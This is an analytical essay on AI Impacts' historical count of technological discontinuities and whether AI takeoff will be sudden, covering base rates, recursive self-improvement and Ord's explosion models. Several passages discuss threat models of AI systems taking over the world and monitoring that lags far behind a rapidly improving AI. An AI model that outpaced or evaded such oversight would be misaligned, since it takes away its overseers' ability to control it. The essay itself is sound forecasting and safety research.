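Grace concluded from this that someone who sees a discontinuity should think further fast progress much more likely. She called this a quick observation that needed checking before anyone relied on it.

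The method itself could produce some of the association. Suppose a technology improves by one unit a year, then switches to 20 units a year and stays there. The first record after the switch represents 20 years' worth of progress at the old rate, made in one year, so the formula gives a 19-year discontinuity even though only the growth rate jumped.

The 14 out of 15 is the share of trends with a change of pace that also jumped at the same time. A forecaster who has just seen a jump would instead want to know how often jumps lead to faster progress, which would require checking what followed each of the 88. The superconductor of 1987 and the Fairey Delta 2 did come with faster growth, but the height record stalled after the Egyptian pyramids.

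### Grace's revision

Grace wrote in the update that discontinuities, and especially large ones, were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)." She had originally inferred that few existed because few suggestions were promising and many turned out not to be discontinuous. The group later received better suggestions, and its more systematic methods found many departures from trend that nobody had noticed by eye, though she was less sure how important those were.

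One reader remembered the update as showing that discontinuities barely happen at all, with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception, and was surprised on returning to it two years later by how many it listed. The data give some support to both impressions, because large robust jumps are rare in a single trend over a decade but fairly common across the whole history of many trends.

AI Impacts does not appear to have updated its count since. The wiki version of the main page (AI Impacts, 2015), last updated in March 2021, gives the same totals. Korzekwa's 2022 essay on major advances describes general patterns that Korzekwa had "not rigorously checked" and gives no new frequency. In 2020 Grace listed as an open question what a more random sample of trends would look like, and Sempere's quick survey still comes closest to answering it.

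## How did AI Impacts apply the base rate to AI?

AI Impacts published its main conclusion about AI on February 23, 2018, two years before it finished counting historical jumps, on a page about the likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI. It first estimated the chance of a large jump without using any specific knowledge of AGI as a technology, and judged it to be quite low. It then examined eleven reasons to think AI is an exception, including recursive feedback, and found none convincing.

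In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Grace explained that the underlying question was whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She found the debate disappointing because it had changed few minds and much of the evidence seemed to exist only in private conversations. She wanted to write down the arguments and invited readers to send any she had missed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had the same idea at the same time and published a similar essay.

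### How low is the base rate?

By 2018 AI Impacts had verified around five jumps of more than ten years. They involved nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aircraft. It called the base rate "extremely low". AI Impacts kept both the phrase and the figure of five when it updated the page in May 2020, a month after publishing the much larger count.

About half the trends in the larger count had a jump of at least ten years, and a third had a large robust one, so "extremely low" is hard to defend as a description of a technology's whole history. But the 2018 argument is about a narrower event, a jump around the time AI reaches human level. At the yearly rate, the chance of a large robust jump in any particular decade is only about 1 percent.

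Another approach is to treat human level as an arbitrary point on the curve, and to combine Sempere's 10 percent with the 38 percent of progress that came from large robust jumps in trends that had any. The chance that AI passes human level during such a jump is then

0.10 × 0.38 ≈ 4 percent

Without any correction for the way AI Impacts chose its trends, the figure is 14 percent.

All these numbers are low, but the lower ones take stronger evidence to overcome. Evidence of 24 to 1 is 24 times as likely to turn up if a jump is coming as if it isn't.

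| Starting chance of a jump | Evidence needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99 to 1 |
| 4 percent | 24 to 1 |
| 14 percent | 6 to 1 |

An argument that hardly matters if the chance of a jump is 1 percent could matter a lot if the chance is 14 percent. The chance is also higher if a jump in any of several abilities would be important. With ten independent abilities at 4 percent each, the chance of at least one jump is about 34 percent. The real figure would be lower because AI abilities tend to improve together.

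Many of AI Impacts' answers to the proposed exceptions also rely on the base rate. AI Impacts often replies that other technologies share the feature in question and rarely jump. If jumps are more common than it thought in 2018, those answers are weaker too.

Yudkowsky questioned this way of arguing in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), a post of first reactions from MIRI. He thought AI Impacts had already improved the debate a lot, but he found it hard to tell when it was using average rates of progress to learn how inputs produce returns, and when it was only placing AI in a class of technologies and demanding strong proof that AI was different. Most of its arguments seem to be of the second kind. This is a legitimate use of an outside view, but it doesn't explain why jumps are rare, so it can't show whether the explanation applies to AI.

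### The human lead over other apes

Humans are vastly more successful than other apes in some ways, though little evolutionary time separates them. Perhaps there is a point near the human level where small changes in a brain bring enormous gains. If evolution reached such a point, AI researchers might too.

AI Impacts answers that evolution selected for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, not for the things humans are unusually good at. It is unclear that humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids at prospering in this way. Someone aiming for human-like success could probably build a mind with a chimpanzee-sized brain that did human things somewhat worse. AI Impacts also suspects that much of the human lead comes from groups, since language lets people share their innovations.

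Yudkowsky did not see how the lack of selection for scientific ability answered the point that hominids got better at science quickly. In 2021 he argued more fully that selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals had produced brains that could also design nuclear plants. A fairly small number of genetic changes had therefore made humans capable in many fields at once, and he took this to be a fact about which minds are possible, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

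Yudkowsky's argument makes it plausible that a small change in design can bring very broad ability, but it doesn't show that AI developers would reach that change before building useful systems that are somewhat less general. Which comes first depends partly on what developers optimize. If they aim directly at broad ability, they should find the intermediate systems that evolution had no reason to produce. They are closer to evolution's position if they train a system on something narrower, such as predicting text, and other abilities appear as a side effect. Even then, they can test for those abilities and build on whatever works.

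The point about groups doesn't guarantee gradual progress either. Lukas Gloor, in the 2019 forum discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, pointed out that Stone Age babies raised today might well grow up to be fairly ordinary people, so modern people owe much of their advantage to what they learn. An AI could read most of that knowledge on the internet, but it might lack the judgment to tell good information from bad. An AI slightly above some threshold of judgment might keep getting better at learning.

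Gloor imagined giving copies of a 12-year-old Gloor the whole internet and a thousand years of subjective time to produce useful research, and thought they would probably fail. Copies of the 19-year-old Gloor might also fail, but they had some chance of producing something extremely useful, and it wasn't obvious to Gloor that the change between those ages would be gradual. Gloor made clear that this is only an intuition, but it shows that a cultural explanation of human success is compatible with a threshold.

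AI Impacts said that further research could make the argument compelling. It asked whether individual humans are radically better than apes at anything evolution might have been selecting for, even indirectly, how much of human success comes from individual ability rather than sharing, and how brain size relates to particular skills. Collecting more historical cases of technologies such as bridges and ships would not help answer these questions.

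### A single simple algorithm

If intelligence depends on one simple idea, researchers might find it in a single step and make enormous progress. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect that such an idea exists. Intelligence evolved relatively quickly, and the mental moves needed to play Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Deep learning might even be the idea, in which case what remains is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments.

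AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and that jumps are rare anyway. It would change its mind only if it had both a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

The larger count didn't test how often simple inventions lead to jumps, because it sorted trends by what they measured and not by how simple the inventions were. A few of the ten large robust events involved a new idea or phenomenon, such as nuclear fission or the theory behind the George Washington Bridge. But nobody has counted the simple ideas that led to no jump, so a rate can't be calculated from these cases.

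In the 2019 discussion, one participant offered matrix multiplication as an example, arguing that a few key insights could cut the time for a huge multiplication from a decade to a second. Another replied that Strassen's algorithm, a famous shortcut for this task, was slower than the textbook method for every matrix that computers could multiply in the 1970s. A simple and surprising idea can therefore have little effect when it first appears, and even decades later this one brought only small gains.

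A new algorithm might have a larger effect if plenty of hardware were already available. Gloor cited Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's argument that such an algorithm can be used to its full potential at once if there is far more hardware than it needs to beat the old methods. Aircraft speed built up in a similar way before the 1919 Atlantic crossing. AI Impacts planned a separate section on jumps from hardware, but still described it as forthcoming in the 2020 version of its page.

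Nate Soares of MIRI thought the word "discontinuity" often led people to misread his position. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he wrote that he expected different groups to build AI in different ways, each with its own learning curve. He expected some of these curves to be very steep early on, so a new system might surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon, shortly after it first works. His example was AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and other board games. Its learning had no massive jumps, but its developers had rebuilt the earlier AlphaGo so thoroughly that the new program learned along a much steeper curve.

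Grace replied that she also usually meant one system doing much better than a previous one, rather than a jump during a single system's training. Soares's scenario would therefore count as a discontinuity in her sense if a new system did far better than all earlier ones. They disagree about how likely such a system is, and the fact that simple inventions rarely cause jumps is a weak argument against someone who has specific reasons to expect one.

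### Payoff thresholds

Smooth technical progress can still cause a jump in value. Boats may get a little better every year, but they are useless for reaching the next island until one can make the trip. AI might also improve smoothly and then pass a point where it is suddenly worth a great deal, or can take over the world.

AI Impacts answers that people who expect a large gain will pay to get it early, until the cost offsets much of the gain. In its example, guns currently shoot at 100 meters per second. A gun that shoots just over 500 meters per second would be a hundred times as useful as one that shoots just under, while other increases in speed help only slightly. Manufacturers will therefore try to build the faster gun even if it costs them nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When they succeed, the speed of guns jumps, but the value to the buyer doesn't because the better gun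 is also much more expensive.

Even if this argument works perfectly, it rules out only a sudden jump in the buyer's gain, and the gain could still abruptly start growing much faster. Suppose, with invented prices, that an ordinary gun is worth $100 and costs $50, so the buyer gains $50. A fast gun is worth $10,000 and at first costs $9,950, so the buyer still gains $50. If the fast gun's cost then falls by 5 percent a year, the gain rises to about $550 after one year and $1,020 after two.

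It also assumes that people know the threshold exists and roughly where it is, which was not true of the atomic bomb until a few years before its first use. And it assumes that effort brings progress. Manufacturers can't get a faster gun by spending more if the gun requires an insight that nobody knows how to find.

Investors must also be willing to pay. Everyone could see the use of a transatlantic telegraph, but the public lost confidence after the first working cable failed in 1858. AI Impacts attributes most of the eight-year wait for its replacement to a lack of support. Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable, and he kept raising money for them. He may have brought the telegraph forward by years. If one person can make that much difference, investors were not responding very efficiently to the expected gain.

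Competition matters because a manufacturer with no rivals doesn't need to spend nearly the whole gain, and could wait until the fast gun became cheap to make and then make a large, sudden profit. Rivals push one another to start as soon as the project is barely worthwhile. There was similar competition to make the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize, and several teams were preparing to fly. The speed record still jumped, as we would expect from the gun example.

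Software is a harder case because developers can copy a program cheaply once they have written it, whereas each fast gun is expensive to make, which keeps the buyer's gain small. AI Impacts treats copying as a separate exception and argues that a new audio player can spread to many machines without causing a jump, because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. But this assumes that a slightly worse program is worth only slightly less, which would be false if there were a payoff threshold. The two exceptions are therefore stronger together than AI Impacts' separate answers suggest.

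The larger count gives the investment argument some support. According to AI Impacts, 11 of the 16 product features had a large jump, compared with none of the six measures of how well a product does its main job. If those six had been as likely to have a large jump as the 38 trends overall, the chance of finding none would have been about 5 percent. But six trends chosen by hand are not conclusive evidence. The *Great Eastern* fits the pattern, since it was a huge jump in ship size but never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. However, somebody overestimated its payoff, so it isn't an example of investors judging the payoff correctly.

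Value after costs may also be the wrong thing to measure. Better guns give an army an advantage over its enemy even if they cost a hundred times as much. If the worry is that AI could give one group power over everyone else, a jump in what AI can do is dangerous even if it was expensive.

AI Impacts thought that even if jumps in value were common, that would strengthen this exception only mildly, because it wouldn't explain why AI should be especially prone to one.

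### Competition with humans

One possible explanation is that AI has to compete with humans. A system slightly worse than a person may be worth little, while one slightly better could replace people across the economy. This requires only that humans do most of the work, not that there is a natural threshold. New technologies rarely overtake anything as widespread and important as human labor.

AI Impacts replies that people vary in skill and that machines are better at some tasks than at others. Unless employers have to choose between a person and a machine, AI can take over gradually, one task at a time. AI Impacts would reconsider if human ability turned out to vary very little in some dimension that matters almost everywhere.

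AI might cross even a wide range of ability quickly. A reading group whose notes appear in the 2019 discussion thought that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein was better evidence for fast progress than the gap between chimpanzees and humans. If slight differences between human brains can produce such a large difference in ability, slight improvements to an AI might do the same. AI Impacts considered a version of this argument about brain size and replied that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it before AI reached human level. That is a reasonable answer about hardware, but it doesn't cover design improvements that nobody has found yet.

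Some jobs do force a choice between a person and a machine. A self-driving car has to be safe in all circumstances before anyone lets it drive, and by then it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts answers that this should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, and since large jumps are rare, such replacements must not cause them often. People can also combine old and new technology, as drivers do when they navigate by computer. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't always work, since a human driver can't use the speed of a computer that thinks fast but can't drive safely. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if it had missed a pattern of such jumps elsewhere.

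The four large robust jumps in speed across the Atlantic, which are part of the larger count, seem to fit this pattern. Each new technology had to cross the whole ocean before its speed counted. These jumps don't show that replacement usually causes large jumps, because they all concern the same ocean and AI Impacts was looking for jumps. But they do weaken the claim that it rarely causes them.

How capable AI must be before it is useful depends on the job. Driving has a minimum standard because a car that fails occasionally can kill people. In much office work, a person can check the AI's output and finish what it can't do, so partial ability is useful much earlier.

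### An open question

AI Impacts had seen no convincing argument that a large discontinuity was more likely in AI than the base rate. It considered the question open, and noted that many people who had thought about the topic disagreed with it. Grace thought "I am probably missing things," because many of those people gave a substantial probability to a takeoff in which one project pulls far ahead. She also thought that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, though this seemed less likely to her.

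Some readers drew firmer conclusions. One reader of *Will AI See Sudden Progress?* said they had moved "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff", though from a position of ignorance. The person who started the 2019 discussion called AI Impacts' page and Christiano's essay "forceful and well-received take-downs", and trusted the advocates of fast takeoff less the longer they went without replying. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that he and his colleagues still disagreed but had not had time to write a thorough response.

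Another participant complained that AI Impacts seemed to have chosen its conclusion first, since almost all its reasoning supported one side. This is partly unfair, because AI Impacts said what would change its mind about nearly every exception. But it did place the whole burden of proof on the exceptions, which is only as reasonable as the base rate it started from.

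## Could AI improve itself explosively without showing a discontinuity?

AI Impacts listed recursive feedback, in which better AI does better AI research, among the possible reasons to expect a discontinuity in AI. But it also wrote that this feedback "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. It added that if growth sped up enough, and soon enough, people would experience something much like a discontinuity. If AI Impacts is right, AI could go through an intelligence explosion without making the kind of jump that the historical search counted.

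### A jump, a change of pace and acceleration

Suppose AI ability has doubled every two years for a long time. It could depart from this trend in at least three ways:

- **A jump in level.** A new system is 64 times as good as the last one, which is twelve years of progress at once. Ability then goes back to doubling every two years.
- **A growth-rate change.** Ability starts doubling every six months and goes on doing so.
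- **Accelerating growth.** Each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The rarity of past discontinuities is direct evidence only about jumps in level. The historical record gives less reassurance about changes in growth rate, since 15 of the 38 trends investigated had a fairly sharp one. The investigation did not count cases of growth that keeps accelerating, and would probably have recorded them as a series of faster trends or as discontinuities. The hyperbola it used for warships was a rare exception.

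Writers on AI also disagree about which of these patterns to call discontinuous. The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) uses the word for a sudden jump in either ability or its growth rate, but not for a single pattern of very fast growth, such as a hyperbola. AI Impacts uses it only for a jump in level, so a lasting change in growth rate can be discontinuous by the essay's definition but not by AI Impacts'.

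The essay's example is world economic output, which roughly fits a hyperbola over the last 10,000 years. This growth can be called continuous because it follows a single trend, or discontinuous because the industrial revolution was sudden on a scale of millennia. The same history can also be described as a sequence of exponential periods, as Yudkowsky did, citing Hanson, with much longer doubling times in 2000 BC or AD 1600 than today.

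In the discussion below the essay, its author quoted the blogger Scott Alexander on why economic growth stopped accelerating. More money used to mean more food, then more people and more researchers, but rich societies no longer turn wealth into population this way. If money could buy AI researchers, the old loop would start again. An acceleration driven by AI would then be a return to a very old trend, though it would look like a sharp break to anyone whose data began in 1950.

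### The same curve measured in different ways

Imagine that the first doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months and that each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The second takes 8.4 months, the third 5.9 and the fourth 4.1. Infinitely many doublings would be complete after

12 + 12(0.7) + 12(0.7)² + … = 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If ability starts at 1, a smooth curve through all the doublings is

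ability at month t = (40 / (40 − t))^1.94

There is no break anywhere in this curve before month 40, though it passes every finite level by then.

A forecaster checks after each doubling and expects the next to take as long as the last. The forecaster therefore expects the second doubling to take 12 months, but it takes 8.4, so it comes 3.6 months early. The third comes 2.5 months early and the fourth 1.8, and the surprises keep shrinking. Even infinitely many of them add up to only 12 months. AI Impacts often averaged the past rate over a longer period, but even if the forecaster averages over everything since month 0, the largest surprise is 4.7 months, far less than the ten years that a substantial discontinuity requires.

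Now suppose that researchers measure ability only at months 27 and 39. They take their past rate from an earlier era, when humans did all the research and ability doubled every two years. Between the two measurements, the time left until month 40 falls from 13 months to 1, so the number of doublings is

log(13 / 1) / log(1 / 0.7) ≈ 7.2

These would have taken 14.4 years at the old rate but took only one. The same curve now contains a 13-year discontinuity.

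Changing one choice at a time shows how much each contributes:

| When researchers measure | Largest jump relative to the latest rate | Largest jump relative to one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| After every doubling | 3.6 months | less than 2 years |
| At months 27 and 39 | 2.9 years | 13.4 years |

In the second row, the latest rate is the average over the previous twelve months. In the table, progress reaches the ten-year threshold only with both an old rate and a long gap between measurements. If researchers measure after every doubling, no doubling can be even two years early, because the old trend allowed only two years for each one.

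These figures give little idea of how much the AI improves. Its ability grows 146-fold between months 27 and 39. A large discontinuity would require at least a century of progress at the old rate, which is fifty doublings, or about a quadrillion-fold improvement. AI could therefore change beyond recognition in a year without producing a large discontinuity.

An older baseline can make jumps smaller as well as bigger. When AI Impacts measured land speed records against one long trend, the discontinuities disappeared, because record speeds had been rising unusually slowly just before jet-powered cars arrived.

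A reader of the 2020 essay doubted that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was real. The reader argued that everything is continuous if one looks closely enough, while over evolutionary time the step from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instant. The reader imagined a program that gained "total cosmic power within a millisecond" and asked what evidence could show whether this was a jump or very fast improvement. The author replied that "continuous" means continuing an existing trend, which makes the idea more useful for predicting the future than for understanding the past. That is a fair answer, but a forecaster still has to say beforehand which trend to use and how often to check it, because otherwise two people with opposing predictions could watch the same AI and both claim to be right.

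### Continuous but fast

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) argues that people often mistakenly take "continuous" to mean slow. Its example is generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. They produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and almost photorealistic ones by late 2018. Each paper made small improvements on the last and used more computing power, and no project leapt ahead of the others.

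The essay argues that recursive feedback fits this pattern too. Before anyone has an AI that far surpasses humans, somebody will have one that surpasses them by a little less. The new system will have to compete with people who already use the older ones, so its advantage should be modest. This would be good for safety, because people could monitor each AI with others that are only slightly worse, and deal with problems as they came up.

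This reassurance depends on how quickly people can replace the monitors. In the invented example, each doubling is an equally modest step, but the eighth, ninth and tenth together take just over two months. An institution that updates its monitoring once a year could be using month-27 systems at month 39 to watch a system 146 times as capable. The essay also acknowledges that a country or company could pull far ahead without a jump. European countries with rifles had a large advantage over people who could not make them, although rifles had improved gradually.

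Smooth progress might even bring powerful AI sooner. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, another forum post, tentatively predicts that it would on average. In a smooth takeoff, AI contributes to AI research at every stage, while in an abrupt one nobody seriously uses it for that until near the end. With the invented numbers, ten doublings take 39 months with feedback and 20 years at the old human rate. The comparison assumes strong feedback from the beginning, so it shows only that progress can be both smooth and fast.

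### Jumps without feedback

A discontinuity doesn't require feedback either. Nobody used the George Washington Bridge to design a longer bridge, or the superconductor of 1987 to discover better superconductors.

Feedback and sudden jumps are easy to confuse because nuclear technology is a famous example of both. Grace distinguished the two in 2015. Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to nuclear physics referred to a single pile of uranium going quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. The historical search instead concerned the leap in explosive power when atomic bombs replaced chemical ones.

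In the 1942 reactor, the feedback produced no jump in the neutron level. Yudkowsky recounts that Fermi's team pulled out the control rod in stages, and each time the level rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that the line on the chart would "climb and continue to climb", and it rose continuously until he shut the reaction down. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier stages would have expected it to level off again, and Yudkowsky thought that relying on that extrapolation could have ended very badly for the University of Chicago.

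The leap in explosive power came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy rather than from chain reactions, which Grace pointed out were also used in older explosives. She saw no obvious counterpart to that energy gap in AI. Vaguely remembering that AI is like nuclear weapons, which arrived abruptly, is therefore not a good reason to conclude that AI will probably arrive abruptly too.

AI could still jump without feedback if researchers found a single powerful algorithm. The new system might be far better than its predecessors at driving or medicine but useless for AI research. In that case progress could return to its old pace, as in the first of the three patterns.

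A jump and feedback could also occur together. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* considers the possibility that some AIs make a few improvements to their own design and then stop, while a slightly better design keeps finding more. Adding one missing component might then start an explosion, which the paper would call discontinuous even if the component had improved the AI only a little. On a graph of ability, the first sign might be an unremarkable data point followed by much faster growth. The historical search would have counted this as a change in the trend, unless the next measurement came late enough to make it look like a jump.

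### Growth without a vertical asymptote

In the invented example, ability becomes infinite at month 40. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally, but many models of AI research have the same feature. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organization Forethought, examined what it takes to produce it. A common model is

dA/dt = kAʳ

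where A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, ability grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which it passes every finite level. (The invented curve has an r of about 1.5.) So in this model, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote.

Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Take instead

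dA/dt = A log(A)

with the solution A(t) = A₀^(eᵗ), where A₀ is the starting ability and is greater than 1. This overtakes every exponential, yet it is finite at every date. Ord grants that few formulas of this kind fall between exponential growth and an asymptote. There is much more room between them once one takes account of the time that each turn of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. An AI can't benefit from its successor's research until somebody has built the successor.

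For example, suppose each turn takes a year and adds the square of the AI's current ability. If ability starts at 1, it reaches 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous equation dA/dt = A² starts from the same point and reaches infinity after one year, when the step-by-step version is only at 2. The step-by-step version never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of turns fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

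An asymptote therefore requires turns that shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Turns of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on would all fit into two years, so adding even one point of ability per turn would produce an asymptote. But if the turns take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and there is no asymptote however much each turn adds.

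A shrinking doubling time does not guarantee that growth reaches a vertical asymptote. If each turn of the self-improvement loop takes a year but brings many more doublings than the last, the average doubling time falls toward zero even though the loop gets no faster. Such growth is faster than exponential but remains finite at any given time.

Ord thinks the loop is very unlikely to be able to become arbitrarily short. An AI might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed.

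Suppose each doubling in the invented example is one turn of the loop, and such a limit keeps any turn from taking less than a month. The first seven doublings are unaffected and finish shortly before month 37. After that, ability doubles once a month. At month 40 it is a little over 1,000 times its starting level instead of infinite, and it is growing about 4,000-fold a year. Measured between months 27 and 39 against the old rate, this curve has an 11-year discontinuity, compared with 13 years for the original. Someone with noisy data could easily fail to tell the two curves apart, even though only the original has an asymptote at month 40.

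Ord finds a trajectory of this general shape quite plausible. Human research first produces exponential growth. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over the work and shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, until ability levels off at some limit. Over a long enough period, this would look mainly like a change in growth rate, with the acceleration as a short transition.

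This makes an explosion hard to recognize while it is happening. If an AI measure grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, many models would predict an asymptote. But if that pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which has no asymptote. Ord argues that no limited stretch of data can show whether an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about the curve, because later growth could slow down or speed up enough to offset the current trend. Measurements of increasing returns are still some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their self-improvement loops take, because that figure is so important and a graph of ability doesn't show it.

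Whether growth has an asymptote depends less on the choice of measure than other questions about growth do. Taking the logarithm of an ability score can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but if the original score goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. One exception is the average time an AI works between mistakes. If the AI stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, this figure becomes infinite, while the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100 percent. The AI's ability has not exploded, and it may still be poor at everything outside those tasks.

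Growth without an asymptote could still be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, so that each year brings a decade of progress at the human rate. A researcher who applied AI Impacts' formula after the first year would subtract that year from the ten years of progress and record a nine-year discontinuity, just too small to count as substantial.

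## Does the lack of a precedent for recursive feedback defeat the comparison?

In every trend that AI Impacts examined, from pyramids to superconductors, the inventors were human. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that this is true of all known technological progress, and that the design of the human brain has stayed essentially constant throughout. Inventors became more numerous, richer and better equipped, but the people who built the Pyramid of Djoser and the people who built the R-7 missile all had brains of roughly 1,250 cubic centimeters, wired in much the same way.

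More history can't fix this problem. Suppose the pace of progress depends on four things:

pace = f(people, tools, knowledge, quality of the minds doing the research)

Historians can learn a lot about the first three because they varied enormously. The fourth hardly varied, so nobody can tell from the record how much the pace would change if it did. A survey of ten thousand trends would have the same gap as a survey of 38. Recursive feedback would keep changing this fourth quantity.

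A comparison between evolution and engineering suggests how much can depend on who does the designing. Natural selection takes about 768 generations to spread one mutation with a 3 percent advantage through a population of a hundred thousand:

2 ln(100,000) / 0.03 ≈ 768

Yudkowsky thought that a graph of how quickly order appeared on Earth would have two discontinuities, one at the start of natural selection and one at the start of human engineering. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. A forecaster who had studied only mutations would not have predicted the second discontinuity.

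### The Lucas critique

The general form of the objection comes from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. A government might conclude that it could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting higher inflation. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued against this kind of inference.

Suppose that workers agree their wages a year ahead, expecting prices to rise by 2 percent. If prices rise by 6 percent instead, labor becomes cheap compared with what firms can charge, and firms hire more people. With invented numbers, the relationship might be

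unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

While workers expect 2 percent inflation, actual inflation of 6 percent lowers unemployment from 6 percent to 4. But if the central bank keeps inflation at 6 percent, workers notice and ask for bigger raises. Expected inflation rises to 6 percent, the term in brackets falls to zero, and unemployment goes back to 6 percent while prices keep rising quickly. In the 1970s, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together.

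In this example, economists would miss the problem in the old data if expected inflation had barely changed while they were collecting them. Lucas wanted economists to model the things that stay fixed when policy changes, such as what people want and what technology allows, and to derive the rest from them. These are the "microfoundations" that Yudkowsky asked for in theories of the intelligence explosion.

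Yudkowsky thought that forecasts based on Moore's Law had the same weakness. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had a chart showing a single trend in which $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, later a thousand brains, and later a billion. Yudkowsky asked him whether the trend could continue unchanged once there were minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered on the spot that the trend would continue because of those minds. He also seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

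Researchers who thought a million times as fast as humans would do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds. They might still have to wait for experiments and factories, but it would be odd to assume that they would need exactly as long as human engineers to develop their next chip.

The Lucas critique shows only that an old relationship may break, not in which direction. The Phillips curve broke in a direction that governments didn't want. To conclude that AI progress will speed up, Yudkowsky must also assume that better researchers do faster research. That is plausible for chips, but the size of the effect depends on how quickly the problems get harder, which nobody has measured.

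The critique also applies to the count of historical jumps, but only once AI does much of the research. Until then, the inventors are still human. Jumps may be rare because human teams take small steps and copy one another, and AI systems might work differently. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel 2020) distinguishes the sudden emergence of human-level AI from an explosive aftermath. The lack of a precedent is a serious problem for forecasting the aftermath from bridges and aircraft, but a smaller one for forecasting emergence, which is what AI Impacts mainly used its base rate for.

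### Curves from a barrel

Yudkowsky also objected to treating the frequency of a pattern in history as its probability for AI. He had collected a long list of growth curves with different shapes. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, for instance, while the number of books written in Europe rose faster than exponentially after the invention of printing. Under the approach he objected to, one would count the curves of each shape and treat AI as a random draw from the list.

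He denied that processes get their curves in this way. Most of the processes on his list behaved fairly regularly over time, which suggests that each had its shape for a reason. The curves also aren't competing estimates of one universal law of growth, so finding ten more exponential trends would teach us about those ten processes but not necessarily about AI.

The argument is strongest when the causes that determine the outcome are known. An anchor's weight and volume determine whether it floats, so someone who knows them doesn't need to count how many objects in the harbor are floating. But if all one knows about an object is that it is in the harbor, the count is a sensible place to start. Forecasters in 2013 knew more than that about AI, but not nearly enough to settle the question from causes alone. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data and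 leave a lot of room for error.

His better complaint about the alternative is that people can't agree on which cases to count. Three people who could all say they were taking the outside view made different comparisons. Kurzweil compared AI to Moore's Law, Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming, and someone in an online discussion compared it to beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true.

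Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a much older case. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams extrapolated a well-measured trend, as Kurzweil later did, although coal is now a strange choice of evidence about the future of thought.

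AI Impacts' collection of technologies is better than these in one respect, since it has explicit rules and measured results. That makes the base rate a more reliable fact about technologies, but it doesn't settle whether self-improving AI belongs among them.

### Feedback loops that never took over

AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common but "very rarely move fast enough and far enough" to dominate the world. The existence of a loop in AI research is therefore a weak reason to expect an explosion, and anyone who predicts one should explain what makes this loop exceptional. AI Impacts didn't know of a good explanation, though it thought candidates probably existed because so many people had discussed the topic. It said a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop could change its mind.

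This reply places AI in a familiar class of technologies that help to improve themselves. Computers, for example, have helped to design better computers for decades. By 2013 the largest Core i7 processors had more than two billion transistors, and Yudkowsky noted that engineers could no longer design chips without computer assistance. This feedback may have helped to sustain Moore's Law, but it did not make chips improve explosively.

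There is a fairly simple possible reason for that, however. Suppose computers do 90 percent of the work of designing a chip, and become so fast that their share takes no time at all. Humans still need as long as before for the other 10 percent, so the whole design takes a tenth of the original time:

maximum speedup = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Still faster computers would add nothing. If the computers' share were 99 percent, the limit would be a 100-fold speedup. If AI did all of the work, there would be no human share to limit the speedup. This could be the special reason that AI Impacts asked for, because loops that run partly through human brains are poor precedents for a loop that doesn't. But experiments, factories and the supply of data could limit the new loop in the same way, and the limit would then depend on their share of the work.

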